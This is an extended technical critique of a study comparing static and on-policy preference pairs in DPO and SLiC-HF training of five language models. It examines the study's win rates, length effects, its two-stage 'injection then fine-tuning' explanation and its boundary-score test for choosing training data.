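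The August 2025 version gives Qwen2.5's gain from the second static round as 3.86 points, but that is the gain over the SFT model. Measured from the end of the first round, like all the other gains, it is 2.03 points. The static gain after a static round was therefore about 5 times the on-policy gain, not 9.41 times as printed.

The five models and three starting points make 15 comparisons between on-policy and static pairs. On-policy pairs did better in four of them, three with Llama-3 and one with Zephyr, each by more than six points. Static pairs did better in the other eleven, but by more than two points in only three.

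### A different loss, and a collapse

To see whether the pattern depends on DPO, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, a loss that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, introduced shortly before DPO. For a chosen response $y_c$, a rejected response $y_r$ and a target answer $y_t$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\!\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x)$$

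The first term increases the chosen response's log-probability relative to the other response's until the gap reaches $\delta$. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the target answer, weighted by $\lambda$, and it keeps the model close to what it had already learned.

The SLiC-HF loss has no reference model, so it depends on the current probabilities of the responses, whereas DPO's loss depends on how much those probabilities have changed. In the worked example, the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one with −110. DPO's loss starts at the same value for every pair. With $\delta = 1$, the first SLiC-HF term starts at 11 for this pair because the model gives the rejected response a higher probability. Once the log-probabilities reach −115 and −125, the term is zero and the pair no longer affects training through it.

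Zhao and colleagues had themselves compared static and on-policy pairs, using a 770-million-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. Their static data were 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from other models. For the on-policy pairs, the SFT model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a judge trained on those human comparisons ranked them. The SFT model's summaries beat human-written references 45% of the time, according to an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. Training with static pairs raised this to 82.9%, and training with on-policy pairs raised it to 86.2%.

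The three-point gap overstates the advantage of on-policy training, because the model that graded the summaries had also labelled the on-policy pairs. When a separate reward model labelled the pairs, on-policy training scored 82.4%, about the same as static training. Human raters assessed only the on-policy version.

Training was less stable with static pairs, however. The loss fell as it should, but the summaries kept getting longer, and the researchers had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. Training on the model's own samples converged reliably. The researchers suspected that the static version had trouble because other models' summaries were too unlike those of the model being trained.

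Sun and colleagues report that their SLiC-HF results resemble the DPO results and fit their conclusions in most cases. The exception is Llama-3 trained on static pairs and then on its own samples. The second round cut its win rate from 28.88 to 12.66, about half its score before any of this training. With DPO, the second round in the same order added 12.84 points.

The cause of the collapse is hard to identify. Without a reference model, only the supervised term limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, and Sun and colleagues don't report $\lambda$, $\delta$ or which answers that term used as targets. The collapse could come from poor settings, a single failed run, or a risk in switching from static to fresh data under some losses. Until someone repeats the run, SLiC-HF provides weaker support for the general pattern than "in most cases" implies.

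### One run each on 805 instructions

All these results come from one benchmark, and Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Chance variation therefore matters, both in which instructions the benchmark contains and in how each training run turns out.

By the rough estimate given earlier, the standard error is about 0.5 points for a win rate of 2% and about 0.8 for a win rate of 5%. Pythia's scores range from 1.02 to 2.79, a difference of about 14 instructions. Phi-2's final comparison, 5.73 against 5.55, is a difference of only one or two instructions, so no single result for these models is strong evidence.

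Still, static pairs beat on-policy pairs in all nine comparisons with the three weakest models. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, this would happen about once in 500 attempts. The comparisons share instructions and judges, so they aren't independent, but their consistency is better evidence than any single gap.

The large differences are less likely to be noise. Zephyr's first-round gap of 7 points is nearly four standard errors by the same rough method, and its gap after a static round is even larger. The evidence is weaker that an on-policy round fails to prepare Zephyr for its own samples. That claim depends on a 3-point lead for static pairs after an on-policy round, which is about one and a half standard errors.

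The variation in scores between training runs is unknown. Scores from on-policy rounds are likely to vary more than those from static rounds, because each on-policy run trains on different random samples, and differences from the first round carry over into the second.

The training settings could also matter. Sun and colleagues list one learning rate, one value of $\beta$ and one epoch for DPO, and don't indicate that they tuned these for each model. A learning rate that works for an 8-billion-parameter model may be too low for a model a fifth of that size, which might explain why Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 barely changed when trained on their own samples. The on-policy pairs also came from only two samples per prompt. Two such responses are often much alike, and a pair chosen from eight or 64 samples would offer a stronger contrast.

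### Longer answers

Training changed the length of the models' answers. The next table gives win rates without the length correction, along with the average answer length in characters.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 length | Zephyr win rate | Zephyr length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.47 | 1,924 | 4.25 | 824 |
| Static | None | 22.85 | 1,605 | 19.99 | 1,903 |
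| On-policy | None | 34.47 | 2,014 | 9.90 | 1,278 |
| Static | Static | 24.38 | 1,723 | 21.67 | 1,757 |
| Static | On-policy | 41.89 | 2,094 | 36.85 | 2,575 |
| On-policy | Static | 36.58 | 2,010 | 19.33 | 1,656 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 50.57 | 2,473 | 18.05 | 1,746 |

With win rates corrected for answer length, Llama-3 gained three times as much from an on-policy round as from a static one. Without the correction, the static round lowered its win rate by 1.6 points, while the on-policy round raised it by 10. The static round looks better after the correction because it had shortened the model's answers. On-policy data suits Llama-3 better by either measure, but the size of the advantage depends on which is used.

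For Qwen2.5, the better choice of data depends on whether the scores are corrected for length. After a first round on static pairs, its plain win rate rose to 11.12 with on-policy pairs and to 10.06 with more static pairs, but its length-controlled score was higher with static pairs.

The two sources rank the same for Zephyr under both measures, but answer length suggests a simpler explanation for its first round. Zephyr's answers began at 824 characters, less than half the length of Llama-3's. One static round more than doubled that length, and one on-policy round increased it by about half. A model that writes short answers seldom samples a long, detailed one, so training on its own pairs can make its answers fuller only in small steps, while UltraFeedback contains many longer answers. The length correction doesn't, and shouldn't, remove the effect of the extra content that a longer answer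 can hold.

Longer answers are not always better. Sun and colleagues print Zephyr's responses to a request to fill in one missing word, the kind of dress a woman was wearing. The SFT model answered "Red". After a static round and then an on-policy round, Zephyr gave ten suggestions, each in a full sentence with added description, and invited further questions. This order had by far the highest score, but many users would find its answer excessive. After the opposite order, Zephyr produced the adjective "flowyairysheerdiaphanous". One example proves little, and the researchers chose this one because it was short.

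The benchmark judge is biased toward its own output, which adds to the uncertainty because Zephyr may have picked up some of GPT-4's style from the static pairs. A second benchmark with a different judge, or a few hundred human comparisons, would have shown how much of Zephyr's gain came from this bias.

### Five models with different histories

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the only model that did better with its own samples from the start. It was also the largest of the five and the only one with earlier preference training, and it had by far the highest starting score. Any of these differences could explain the result, but size alone is unlikely to, because Pythia has almost as many parameters as Zephyr and scored lower than Phi-2 throughout.

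Earlier preference training may well explain the difference between Llama-3 and Zephyr. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to tell good answers from bad ones, so it may have had little left to learn from UltraFeedback's pairs. A direct test would give the base version of Llama-3 only supervised fine-tuning and run the four orders again. If static pairs then did better in the first round, the model's training history would explain the difference better than its architecture or pretraining.

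Zephyr's results avoid this problem because they compare a model with itself, but they have a different one. Sun and colleagues describe a single static dataset, so a second static round presumably reused pairs that the model had already seen, while a second on-policy round always brought new responses. Repetition could therefore explain some of the drop in Zephyr's static gain, from 12.65 points to 3.00. When the first round was on-policy, the static pairs were new to the model in the second round, and they still added 8.52 points. Llama-3 shows the same pattern with smaller gains, 0.10 points from repeated pairs and 2.32 from new ones.

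Repetition can't fully explain these results, because Qwen2.5 gained slightly more from its second static round than from its first, and Pythia improved only in the second. Repetition also can't explain why Zephyr gained 5.58 points from its own samples at the start but 12.51 after a static round. Something about the static round made Zephyr's own samples more useful. Using a different half of UltraFeedback for each round would have separated the two effects with little extra effort.

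### Newer comparisons

None of the five models is newer than 2024. Later experiments have compared fresh and static data on other models, but their designs only partly overlap with this one.

Zhang and colleagues found that EuroLLM-9B gained little from training on aya-3B's responses, while aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 cases when trained on its own. This fits Llama-3's pattern, but EuroLLM-9B's outside responses came from a smaller model, whereas Zephyr had learned from a pool that included responses from much stronger models.

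*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports a result that looks more like Zephyr's, with Qwen2.5-3B doing better on offline pairs than on fresh ones. The judge, a fine-tuned model with only 0.5 billion parameters, could not reliably tell the new responses apart. PairRM is slightly smaller, so poor labels on pairs of similar, short answers might have held Zephyr back in its first on-policy round, although PairRM's labels were evidently good enough for Llama-3 to learn from its own samples.

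*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (ICML 2026) reports that on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and kept improving from round to round. Its theory defines the offline case as learning from samples of the initial model, so it compares fresh and old samples from the same source, whereas Zephyr's advantage came from responses written by other models.

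## The two-stage explanation and how it was tested

Zephyr gained more from static pairs at first, but more from its own samples after one round of static training. Sun and colleagues explain this with the alignment stage assumption, which divides preference training into two stages. In the preference injection stage, a model rarely writes responses the judge would rate highly, so it learns little from comparing its own responses and needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it writes good responses often enough that high-quality pairs, usually its own samples, help it more.

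A weak model might need outside examples because it rarely writes good answers itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes a really good answer once in 200 attempts. With two samples for each of the static dataset's roughly 61,000 prompts, only about 600 pairs would contain such an answer, and the judge would be choosing between mediocre answers in the rest. If the model wrote one that good once in five attempts, about 22,000 pairs would contain one.

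Sun and colleagues use "diversity" to mean differences among responses, not disagreement among judges. They argue for it partly because DPO treats each recorded choice as certain, which is nearly right when one response is much better but badly wrong when the two are about equally good. This supports having a large contrast within each pair, but not having many writers or styles across the dataset, although "diversity" could mean either.

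Sun and colleagues compare their two stages to exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning. A learner explores by trying unfamiliar actions to find out what earns reward, and exploits by repeating what has worked. They treat training on varied pairs as exploration and training on high-quality pairs as exploitation. The analogy is loose, because a reinforcement learner explores through its own attempts, while here other models wrote the varied responses. Elsewhere, they describe the later stage as the one in which the model explores high-reward responses.

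### What would count against it

The division into stages is by itself close to a definition. A model is in the injection stage if static pairs help it more and in the fine-tuning stage if its own samples help it more, so the result of any single round fits one stage or the other. Two further claims make the assumption testable.

One prediction of the two-stage explanation is that the stages come in a fixed order. Once a model gains more from its own samples than from static pairs, it should not go back to gaining more from static pairs, as long as the static dataset and judge stay the same. Only Llama-3 could have shown such a reversal within two rounds, and it didn't. The dataset and judge have to stay the same because, according to Sun and colleagues, a model can be in different stages relative to different datasets.

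The other claim is that diversity matters early and quality matters late, regardless of who wrote the responses. If so, a narrow set of excellent responses should do worse than UltraFeedback in Zephyr's first round, but better after a round of training on static data. The opposite result in either case would count against the claim.

### Training Zephyr on Llama-3's responses

To test this, Sun and colleagues had the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM labelled the pairs. Both responses in each pair come from the same model, as with Zephyr's own samples, but that model is Llama rather than Zephyr. The researchers trained Zephyr on these pairs for one round, starting from either the SFT model or the checkpoint that had finished a static round.

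| Starting point | Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Gain | Plain win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Static | 20.77 | 12.65 | 19.99 | 1,903 |
| SFT model | Llama-3's samples | 13.53 | 5.41 | 10.15 | 1,223 |
| SFT model | Zephyr's own samples | 13.70 | 5.58 | 9.90 | 1,278 |
| After a static round | Static | 23.77 | 3.00 | 21.67 | 1,757 |
| After a static round | Llama-3's samples | 29.32 | 8.55 | 37.03 | 2,666 |
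| After a static round | Zephyr's own samples | 33.28 | 12.51 | 36.85 | 2,575 |

Both results match the prediction. Compared with static data, Llama-3's own samples produced less than half the gain in the first round and nearly three times the gain afterward.

The first-round result is more surprising. Llama-3's responses were much better than Zephyr's at that point, with a win rate of 24.59 against 8.12, but training on them improved Zephyr no more than training on its own responses did. Neither the quality nor the origin of the responses seems to have made any difference.

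### How the researchers measured quality and diversity

GPT-4 Turbo judged the quality of responses to 805 prompts from the training set, following the AlpacaEval procedure. Each comparison was between a random response from the Llama-3 pair and the chosen response from the static pair. Llama-3's responses had a length-controlled win rate of 58.84%, about five standard errors above 50%. This probably understates their lead, because the static response was always the better one in its pair. However, the win rate reflects GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, while PairRM labelled the training pairs.

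The evidence on diversity is weaker. Sun and colleagues define it as the average difference in log-probability between the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ over $N$ pairs:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c^i|x^i) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r^i|x^i)\big]$$

The formula averages signed differences, so positive and negative values can cancel. Two pairs with differences of +50 and −50 average to zero, as do two pairs with differences of +1 and −1. The formula can therefore assign zero diversity to a dataset whose pairs contrast strongly.

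In practice, the researchers judged diversity by plotting the difference while training Zephyr and two Qwen models. The curve for static pairs fluctuated widely, while the curves for Llama-3's samples and on-policy samples stayed close to zero. Fluctuation is a better guide to diversity than the formula. If each point on the curve averages a batch of 128 pairs, differences with a standard deviation of 100 would typically shift a point by about 9, and differences with a standard deviation of 20 by less than 2.

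But the fluctuation could come largely from differences in response length. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so pairing a long response with a short one produces a large difference regardless of their content. Training also changes the log-probabilities. Measuring the spread per token before training would avoid both problems.

### Contrast within pairs or variety across them

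The static pairs were also built differently from Llama-3's. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by whether the two responses in a pair come from the same source, and UltraFeedback's come from different sources. The standard paired version of UltraFeedback matches the highest-scoring of four models' answers with one of the other three at random. Compared with Llama-3's pairs, the static pairs therefore come from more models across the dataset and probably have a wider quality gap within each pair. The experiment changed both at once, so its results don't show which one helped Zephyr.

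Contrast within pairs is a plausible explanation, because DPO pushes the two responses in opposite directions and the effects of features they share largely cancel. If two Llama-3 answers are both clear and detailed, the pair gives Zephyr little push towards clarity or detail. The answer lengths fit this explanation. Llama-3's answers on the benchmark averaged 1,924 characters, but training on its pairs lengthened Zephyr's answers only from 824 to 1,223, slightly less than training on Zephyr's own samples did. Tang and colleagues had seen something similar when their SFT model learned almost nothing from pairs of polished responses.

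One way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to divide the prompts among UltraFeedback's 17 models and have one model generate both responses to each prompt. The dataset would still include responses from all 17 models, but there would be much less contrast within each pair.

Separate evidence suggests that the number of models writing the responses matters. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started with a dataset of responses written by many models and judged by a language model. They replaced the responses so that Qwen3-4B wrote every chosen one and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. All the models they trained on the original dataset improved on average, but half of the same models got worse when trained on the two-model version, and the others stayed level or improved much less.

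Curci and colleagues' explanation is that when the same two writers produce every pair, the writers' styles reveal which response is labeled as chosen. If one writer uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing the chosen response from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. A model can then reduce its loss by learning to prefer bullet points instead of better answers. When they drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, average scores rose above the single-pair results for three of the four models they trained. Gemma2-2B's gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The judged dataset still did much better.

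This supports using many writers, but it doesn't explain Zephyr's first round. Llama-3 wrote both responses in each pair in that round, so differences between writers could not reveal which response PairRM had chosen.

### Gains in points and gains in odds

Sun and colleagues conclude that quality matters more in the later stage partly because Llama-3's samples added 8.55 points after the static round and 5.41 before it. But the improvement that a percentage point represents depends on the starting win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fixed improvement in a response's score multiplies its odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by a fixed factor. The table converts the length-controlled win rates to odds.

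| Training pairs | Odds multiplied by, from the SFT model | Odds multiplied by, after a static round |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2.97 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3's samples | 1.77 | 1.58 |
| Zephyr's own samples | 1.80 | 1.90 |

These factors are rough because each win rate averages over 805 different instructions, but they still change the interpretation considerably. After the static round, static pairs lost most of their effect, while Llama-3's samples became only slightly less effective and Zephyr's own samples worked about as well as before.

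The static round may still have made Zephyr's own samples more useful, but by much less than the rise from 5.58 to 12.51 points suggests. A round of training on Zephyr's own samples multiplied the odds by 1.90 after a static round and by 1.49 after an on-policy round.

The ranking within each round is the same on both scales, so static pairs still did best at first and worst later. However, Zephyr had probably seen the static pairs before, while Llama-3's responses were new to it. Training on Llama-3's samples first and static pairs second would help to settle whether a model needs diversity early on. If it does, static pairs should still give a large gain after a round on Llama-3's narrow samples.

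### Does it matter that the samples are Zephyr's own?

After the static round, Zephyr's win rate was 20.77, a little below Llama-3's 24.59, so Llama-3's responses were probably somewhat better. If only quality mattered, training Zephyr on them should have helped at least as much as training it on its own samples. Instead, its own samples produced a length-controlled win rate about 4 points higher.

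The lead from training on Zephyr's own samples is only about 1.7 standard errors. Without the length correction, the model trained on Llama-3's samples was 0.18 points ahead. The correction lowered that model's score by 7.7 points and the other's by 3.6, although their average answer lengths differed by less than 4%. If the lead is real, something besides quality made Zephyr's own samples useful.

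Sun and colleagues argue against the obvious explanation, distribution shift, which holds that training works best on responses the current model is likely to write and that other models' responses are a poor match. They take this to mean that on-policy data is always better, and point out that Phi-2 got worse with its own samples and slightly better with static pairs. The gap in favor of static pairs was much larger in Zephyr's first round. They also argue that Llama-3 is very different from Zephyr, yet its samples worked as well as Zephyr's own at the start.

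The reply is a good argument against the claim that fresh samples always work better, but few researchers make that claim. Tajwar and colleagues, for example, expect fresh sampling to matter much more in some conditions than in others. A match between the data and the model could be one advantage among several. It may be too small to outweigh the benefits of UltraFeedback in Zephyr's first round, but large enough to notice when the alternative is a similar set of pairs from Llama-3.

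The pairs from aya-3B that Zhang and colleagues gave EuroLLM-9B can't show which explanation is right. They probably lacked both the diversity and the quality that Sun and colleagues consider important, so we would expect them to help little under either explanation.

### A simpler account

Perhaps static data simply help when they are better than the model's own responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports this view, finding that a stronger contrast between the chosen and rejected responses helps largely because the chosen response is then usually better.

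This would explain most of the two-round results without assuming that training has stages. A random response from Llama-3 usually beat UltraFeedback's chosen one, so Llama-3 could learn little from the static pairs. The original Zephyr wrote much worse answers and could learn a lot from the same pairs. After a static round, its answers were closer in quality to the dataset's, so it could learn less from those pairs.

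The main evidence against the simpler account is Zephyr's first round of training on Llama-3's samples. Those responses were better than both Zephyr's and UltraFeedback's, so under that account they should have produced the largest gain, but they produced the smallest. This result makes Sun and colleagues' experiment valuable, even though its measure of diversity is poor.

The simpler account can be repaired by adding that the rejected response must lack whatever makes the chosen one better. Two good answers from Llama-3 often fail that condition, while a strong and a weak answer from UltraFeedback often meet it. If diversity means contrast within a pair, as the researchers' formula implies, the repaired account and the two-stage explanation are nearly equivalent for the first round. They differ more if diversity means having many writers. Pairing Llama-3's responses with Zephyr's own would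 give high quality and strong contrast with only two writers, although the writers' styles would then reveal which response was chosen, as Curci and colleagues warn.

### Weak models and unlikely answers

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples help most when the reference model is unlikely to give the best responses. This condition fits Phi-2 and the original Zephyr better than Llama-3, so the finding seems to predict that fresh samples would help those two models more than Llama-3, which is the reverse of what happened.

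The two studies used very different static data, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. In most of Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, the static data were older samples from the same model or its starting point. If that model rarely gives a good answer, few of its old samples will be good. UltraFeedback already contains answers, written by stronger models, that Zephyr would take a long time to find. A weak model could therefore do better with fresh samples than with its own old ones, and better still with other models' answers. Only the Skew Length result fits this explanation less well, but short answers are unusually easy to find by sampling.

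Tajwar and colleagues' main tests also used fresher samples, at most three updates old, while those in Zephyr's rounds were up to about 500 updates old. If a weak model benefits from sampling because each improvement makes the next one easier to find, sampling once per round would lose much of that benefit. Sun and colleagues' experiment may therefore underestimate how much fresh samples can help weak models. Adding continuous sampling and a set of old samples from the SFT model to Zephyr's first round would test both differences.

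### A gradual change

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues illustrate alignment as a continuous transition between the stages, and they don't claim that a model crosses a sharp boundary. In the conference version, they call the two-stage assumption a simplification and suggest that future work explore smoother, more adaptive blends of data instead of a rigid switch. Li and Khashabi had already found that a simple mix of static and on-policy pairs worked better than either alone.

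If the change is gradual, the best share of static pairs should fall as a model improves. Testing this would require trying several mixtures of static and fresh pairs at several points in training, but each of Zephyr's rounds used only one kind of pair.

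## Measuring which stage a model is in

The two-stage explanation is useful only if developers can tell which stage a model is in before they start a round of training. Sun and colleagues propose a test, boundary measurement, in which a judge compares the model's responses with those in the static dataset. If the model's responses win more often, developers should train the model on its own samples, and otherwise on the static pairs.

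### Counting wins

The test uses prompts for which the static dataset already has a pair of responses. For each prompt:

1. The model writes two new responses.
2. The judge compares each new response with each static one, which makes four comparisons.
3. Each comparison adds one win, either to the model's total or to the dataset's.

The judge never compares the model's two responses with each other, and it ignores which static response was chosen and which rejected. The boundary score is the model's share of all the wins:

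$$B = \frac{V_{\text{own}}}{V_{\text{own}} + V_{\text{static}}}$$

A score below one half places the model in the preference injection stage, and any other score places it in the preference fine-tuning stage.

Sun and colleagues used PairRM as the judge and 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback's test split, which gives 8,000 comparisons. The original Zephyr scored 0.40, equivalent to winning 3,200 of them. This score puts it in the injection stage, so under the test, it should be trained on static pairs.

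The caption of the paper's results table instead defines the score as the static responses' share of the wins. This must be a mistake, because the caption also places scores below one half in the injection stage, and the algorithm puts a model in that stage when the static responses win more often. The scores given here are therefore the share won by the model's own responses.

The random choice of prompts has little effect on the score. Even if the four comparisons for each prompt always came out the same way, the standard error would be about 0.011, so a score of 0.40 would be about nine standard errors below 0.5.

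The test is easier to pass than it looks because it counts both static responses equally. A model that beat 45% of the chosen responses and 79% of the rejected ones would score 0.62, the same as Llama-3. It would be in the fine-tuning stage even though it lost to most of the chosen responses, which DPO treats as good examples.

### What the test costs

Sun and colleagues estimate that the measurement takes 3.2% as much compute as one epoch of training. That is almost exactly the ratio of the 2,000 test prompts to the 61,135 training prompts, so it may not reflect measured running time. The model writes 4,000 responses for the test, compared with about 122,000 for a full on-policy round. A static round requires no sampling, so the test adds proportionally more to its compute, though probably still not much.

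The 8,000 judgments take little compute because PairRM is small. A large language model judge would need more, and human raters would probably cost more than the training itself.

After a static round, the model has already trained on the static responses to the training prompts, which could distort a comparison made on those prompts. Using separate prompts avoids this, but measuring on the training prompts would save some sampling, because a team could reuse the new responses as on-policy data if the score favoured them.

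### From an ideal distribution to a win rate

"Train on whichever responses the judge likes better" is a sensible rule of thumb without any theory. Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical justification, which starts by turning the judge's preferences into an ideal distribution over responses, $\pi_G$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1|x) - \log \pi_G(y_2|x)\big)$$

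The right-hand side equals $\pi_G(y_1|x)$ divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If the judge prefers one response to another 80% of the time, the ideal distribution makes the preferred response four times as probable as the other. The judge's preferences fix all such ratios, and the probabilities must add up to one, so at most one distribution can fit those preferences.

Sun and colleagues then argue that DPO could reach the best possible model only with unlimited preference data, because a finite dataset provides no information about the pairs it leaves out. They conclude that the best finite dataset is the one whose responses come from a distribution closest to the ideal.

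Nobody can measure that distance directly, because it would require summing probabilities over all possible text. The substitute is preference consistency, the share of response pairs that a source of responses ranks in the same order as the judge. A source ranks higher the response to which it assigns the higher probability.

Suppose each pair has one response from the model and one from the static dataset, and each source always gives its own response the higher probability. A source then agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers its response, so its consistency with the judge equals its share of wins. The source with more wins should therefore be closer to the ideal. The boundary measurement makes this comparison with two responses from each source.

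### Gaps in the argument

Some of the errors in this derivation do little harm. For example, one theorem wrongly states that for any trained model and reference model, exactly one reward function makes the trained model optimal. Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves both the preferences and the optimal model unchanged. Sun and colleagues' proof varies the reward of one response while holding the others fixed, so it misses the case where all the rewards rise by the same amount. This mistake doesn't affect the boundary score, which uses only preferences between responses to the same prompt.

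The claim about unlimited data is also too strong. If we know exactly how often A beats B and how often B beats C, we can use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how often A beats C, so a dataset doesn't need to include every pair. The argument still holds because real datasets contain far too few comparisons to determine every preference.

Sun and colleagues deliberately left the reference model and $\beta$ out of the ideal distribution so that it would not depend on training settings. DPO's own target depends on both. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in their experiments, an 80% preference for one response over another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities in DPO's target by $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, rather than by 4.

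Without a reference model, only the judge's scores in the definition favour fluent text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{1351}$ sequences of 300 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. An answer that leads by 5 points already wins 99% of comparisons, but good answers would need a lead of thousands of points to outweigh so many bad ones. For any realistic judge, a sample from the "ideal" distribution would almost certainly be nonsense. The definition can still serve to compare rankings, but a model closer to this distribution does not necessarily write better.

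It also requires a judge whose preferences follow from one score per response. LLM-Blender describes PairRM as reading the two responses side by side instead of scoring each alone. PairRM could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no ideal distribution would exist.

Perfect consistency is only a necessary condition for two preference distributions to be identical, although Sun and colleagues call it a sufficient one. Suppose one source gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 90%, 9% and 1%. Both sources rank every pair the same way, but by the formula above, the top response beats the second 62.5% of the time under the first source and 91% of the time under the other.

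### Does each source find its own responses likelier?

Inferring a win rate from consistency requires assuming that each source gives its own responses higher probabilities. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption for the model, using nine checkpoints of Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2. The model gave its own response the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. They could not test the assumption for the static responses, which came from many models and so aren't described by a single set of probabilities, but assumed that it holds there too.

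Length is a reason to doubt that, since extra tokens lower a response's probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a DPO-trained Zephyr gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The rate was 42% with ordinary probabilities and 54% after correcting for length.

Suppose the model's response has 200 tokens and the static one has 300, and each source gives tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 in its own response and −0.6 in the other's. The model then assigns a total log-probability of −100 to its own response and −180 to the static one, as the assumption requires. But the static source assigns −150 to its own response and −120 to the model's. The shorter response is more likely under both sources, so the untested half of the assumption fails.

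Length can't explain all of the measured rates, because Zephyr's stayed near 90% after a static round more than doubled the length of its benchmark answers.

Such failures may not change the test's verdict. Let $w$ be the model's share of wins, $a$ the share of comparisons in which the model finds its own response likelier, and $b$ the same share for the static source. If these rankings are unrelated to the judge's choices, the model's consistency minus the static source's is

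$$\big[wa + (1-w)(1-a)\big] - \big[(1-w)b + w(1-b)\big] = (2w-1)(a+b-1)$$

As long as $a + b$ is more than 1, the sign depends only on whether $w$ is above one half. For the original Zephyr, $a$ is 0.888, so this condition holds if the static source assigns a higher likelihood to its own responses in more than 11.2% of comparisons.

However, the rankings may well be related to the judge's choices, since many judges favour longer responses and every model gives longer responses lower probabilities. When both sources assign the same response a higher probability, the comparison adds equally to both consistencies, so it cancels out. The result therefore depends on the remaining comparisons, where the model's share of wins could be quite different.

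A win rate is probably the better measure. Chen and colleagues tested a wide range of preference-trained models and found that most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but then the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. Tang and colleagues' online models also wrote better answers without becoming good at ranking static pairs. Preference consistency, even when measured properly, is therefore a weak guide to how well a model writes. The boundary score measures writing quality more directly, though the theory doesn't explain why it should.

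### Nothing in the score measures diversity

Even a perfect measure of closeness to the ideal distribution would identify only the source whose responses the judge ranks more highly, which may not be the source that improves the model more. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a model in the injection stage needs diverse data, but the boundary score doesn't depend on diversity. A dataset from 17 writers would get the same score as one from a single writer if the judge ranked their responses equally highly.

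In their experiment with Llama-3's samples, those samples and Zephyr's own produced almost the same gain in Zephyr's first round. By a rough estimate, however, the boundary test would have firmly recommended Llama-3's. They report no boundary score for Zephyr against Llama-3's samples, but the original Zephyr won 40% of its comparisons with UltraFeedback's static responses and Llama-3 won 62%. Converting these to odds and dividing suggests that Zephyr would win about 29% of comparisons with Llama-3.

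After a static round, Zephyr's score against UltraFeedback was 0.66, slightly higher than Llama-3's. The same calculation gives Zephyr about 54% of the wins, so the test would narrowly favour Zephyr's own samples, which did turn out better. This could also explain their lead of about 4 points. AlpacaEval ranked Llama-3 above Zephyr at that point, but PairRM, which labelled the training pairs, seems to have rated Zephyr's responses at least as highly.

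### Scores and results for 24 starting points

Sun and colleagues measured the boundary score before each round of their two-round experiments, so the score can be compared with that round's result. The next table covers the five models they trained with DPO and the three they also trained with SLiC-HF. Each cell gives the score at the start of the round, the data source that led to the higher length-controlled win rate, and that source's lead in points.

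| Loss and model | Original checkpoint | After a static round | After an on-policy round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3 | 0.62, own by 6.31 | 0.66, own by 12.74 | 0.69, own by 8.16 |
| DPO, Zephyr | 0.40, static by 7.07 | 0.66, own by 9.51 | **0.58, static by 3.06** |
| DPO, Phi-2 | 0.23, static by 1.76 | 0.25, static by 1.52 | 0.23, static by 0.18 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5 | 0.35, static by 2.39 | 0.47, static by 1.62 | 0.38, static by 1.33 |
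| DPO, Pythia | below 0.5, static by 0.26 | below 0.5, static by 0.50 | below 0.5, static by 0.58 |
| SLiC-HF, Llama-3 | 0.62, own by 2.18 | **0.66, static by 15.52** | 0.71, own by 6.83 |
| SLiC-HF, Zephyr | 0.40, static by 2.47 | 0.65, own by 3.73 | 0.60, own by 0.09 |
| SLiC-HF, Phi-2 | 0.23, static by 0.65 | 0.40, static by 0.78 | 0.35, static by 0.37 |

The score picked the better source in 22 of 24 cases (14 of 15 with DPO and 8 of 9 with SLiC-HF). The two misses are in bold. Three of the original checkpoints appear under both losses, so the 24 cases cover only 21 different checkpoints.

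In half of the cases, the lead was less than 2 points, which is too small to be convincing. In one of these, Zephyr's own samples won by 0.09 points, which counts as a success but could easily have gone the other way. Of the 12 cases with larger leads, the score predicted 10 correctly.

The results also provide little evidence about whether 0.50 is the right cutoff. No checkpoint scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so any cutoff in that range gives the same 22 successes, and a cutoff of 0.59 gives 23.

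### Simpler rules do nearly as well

Static pairs did better in 16 of the 24 cases, so always choosing them would be right two-thirds of the time. Training Llama-3 on its own samples and every other model on static pairs would be the right choice in 20 cases. The boundary score is right in 22, only two more, because most models stayed in one stage throughout.

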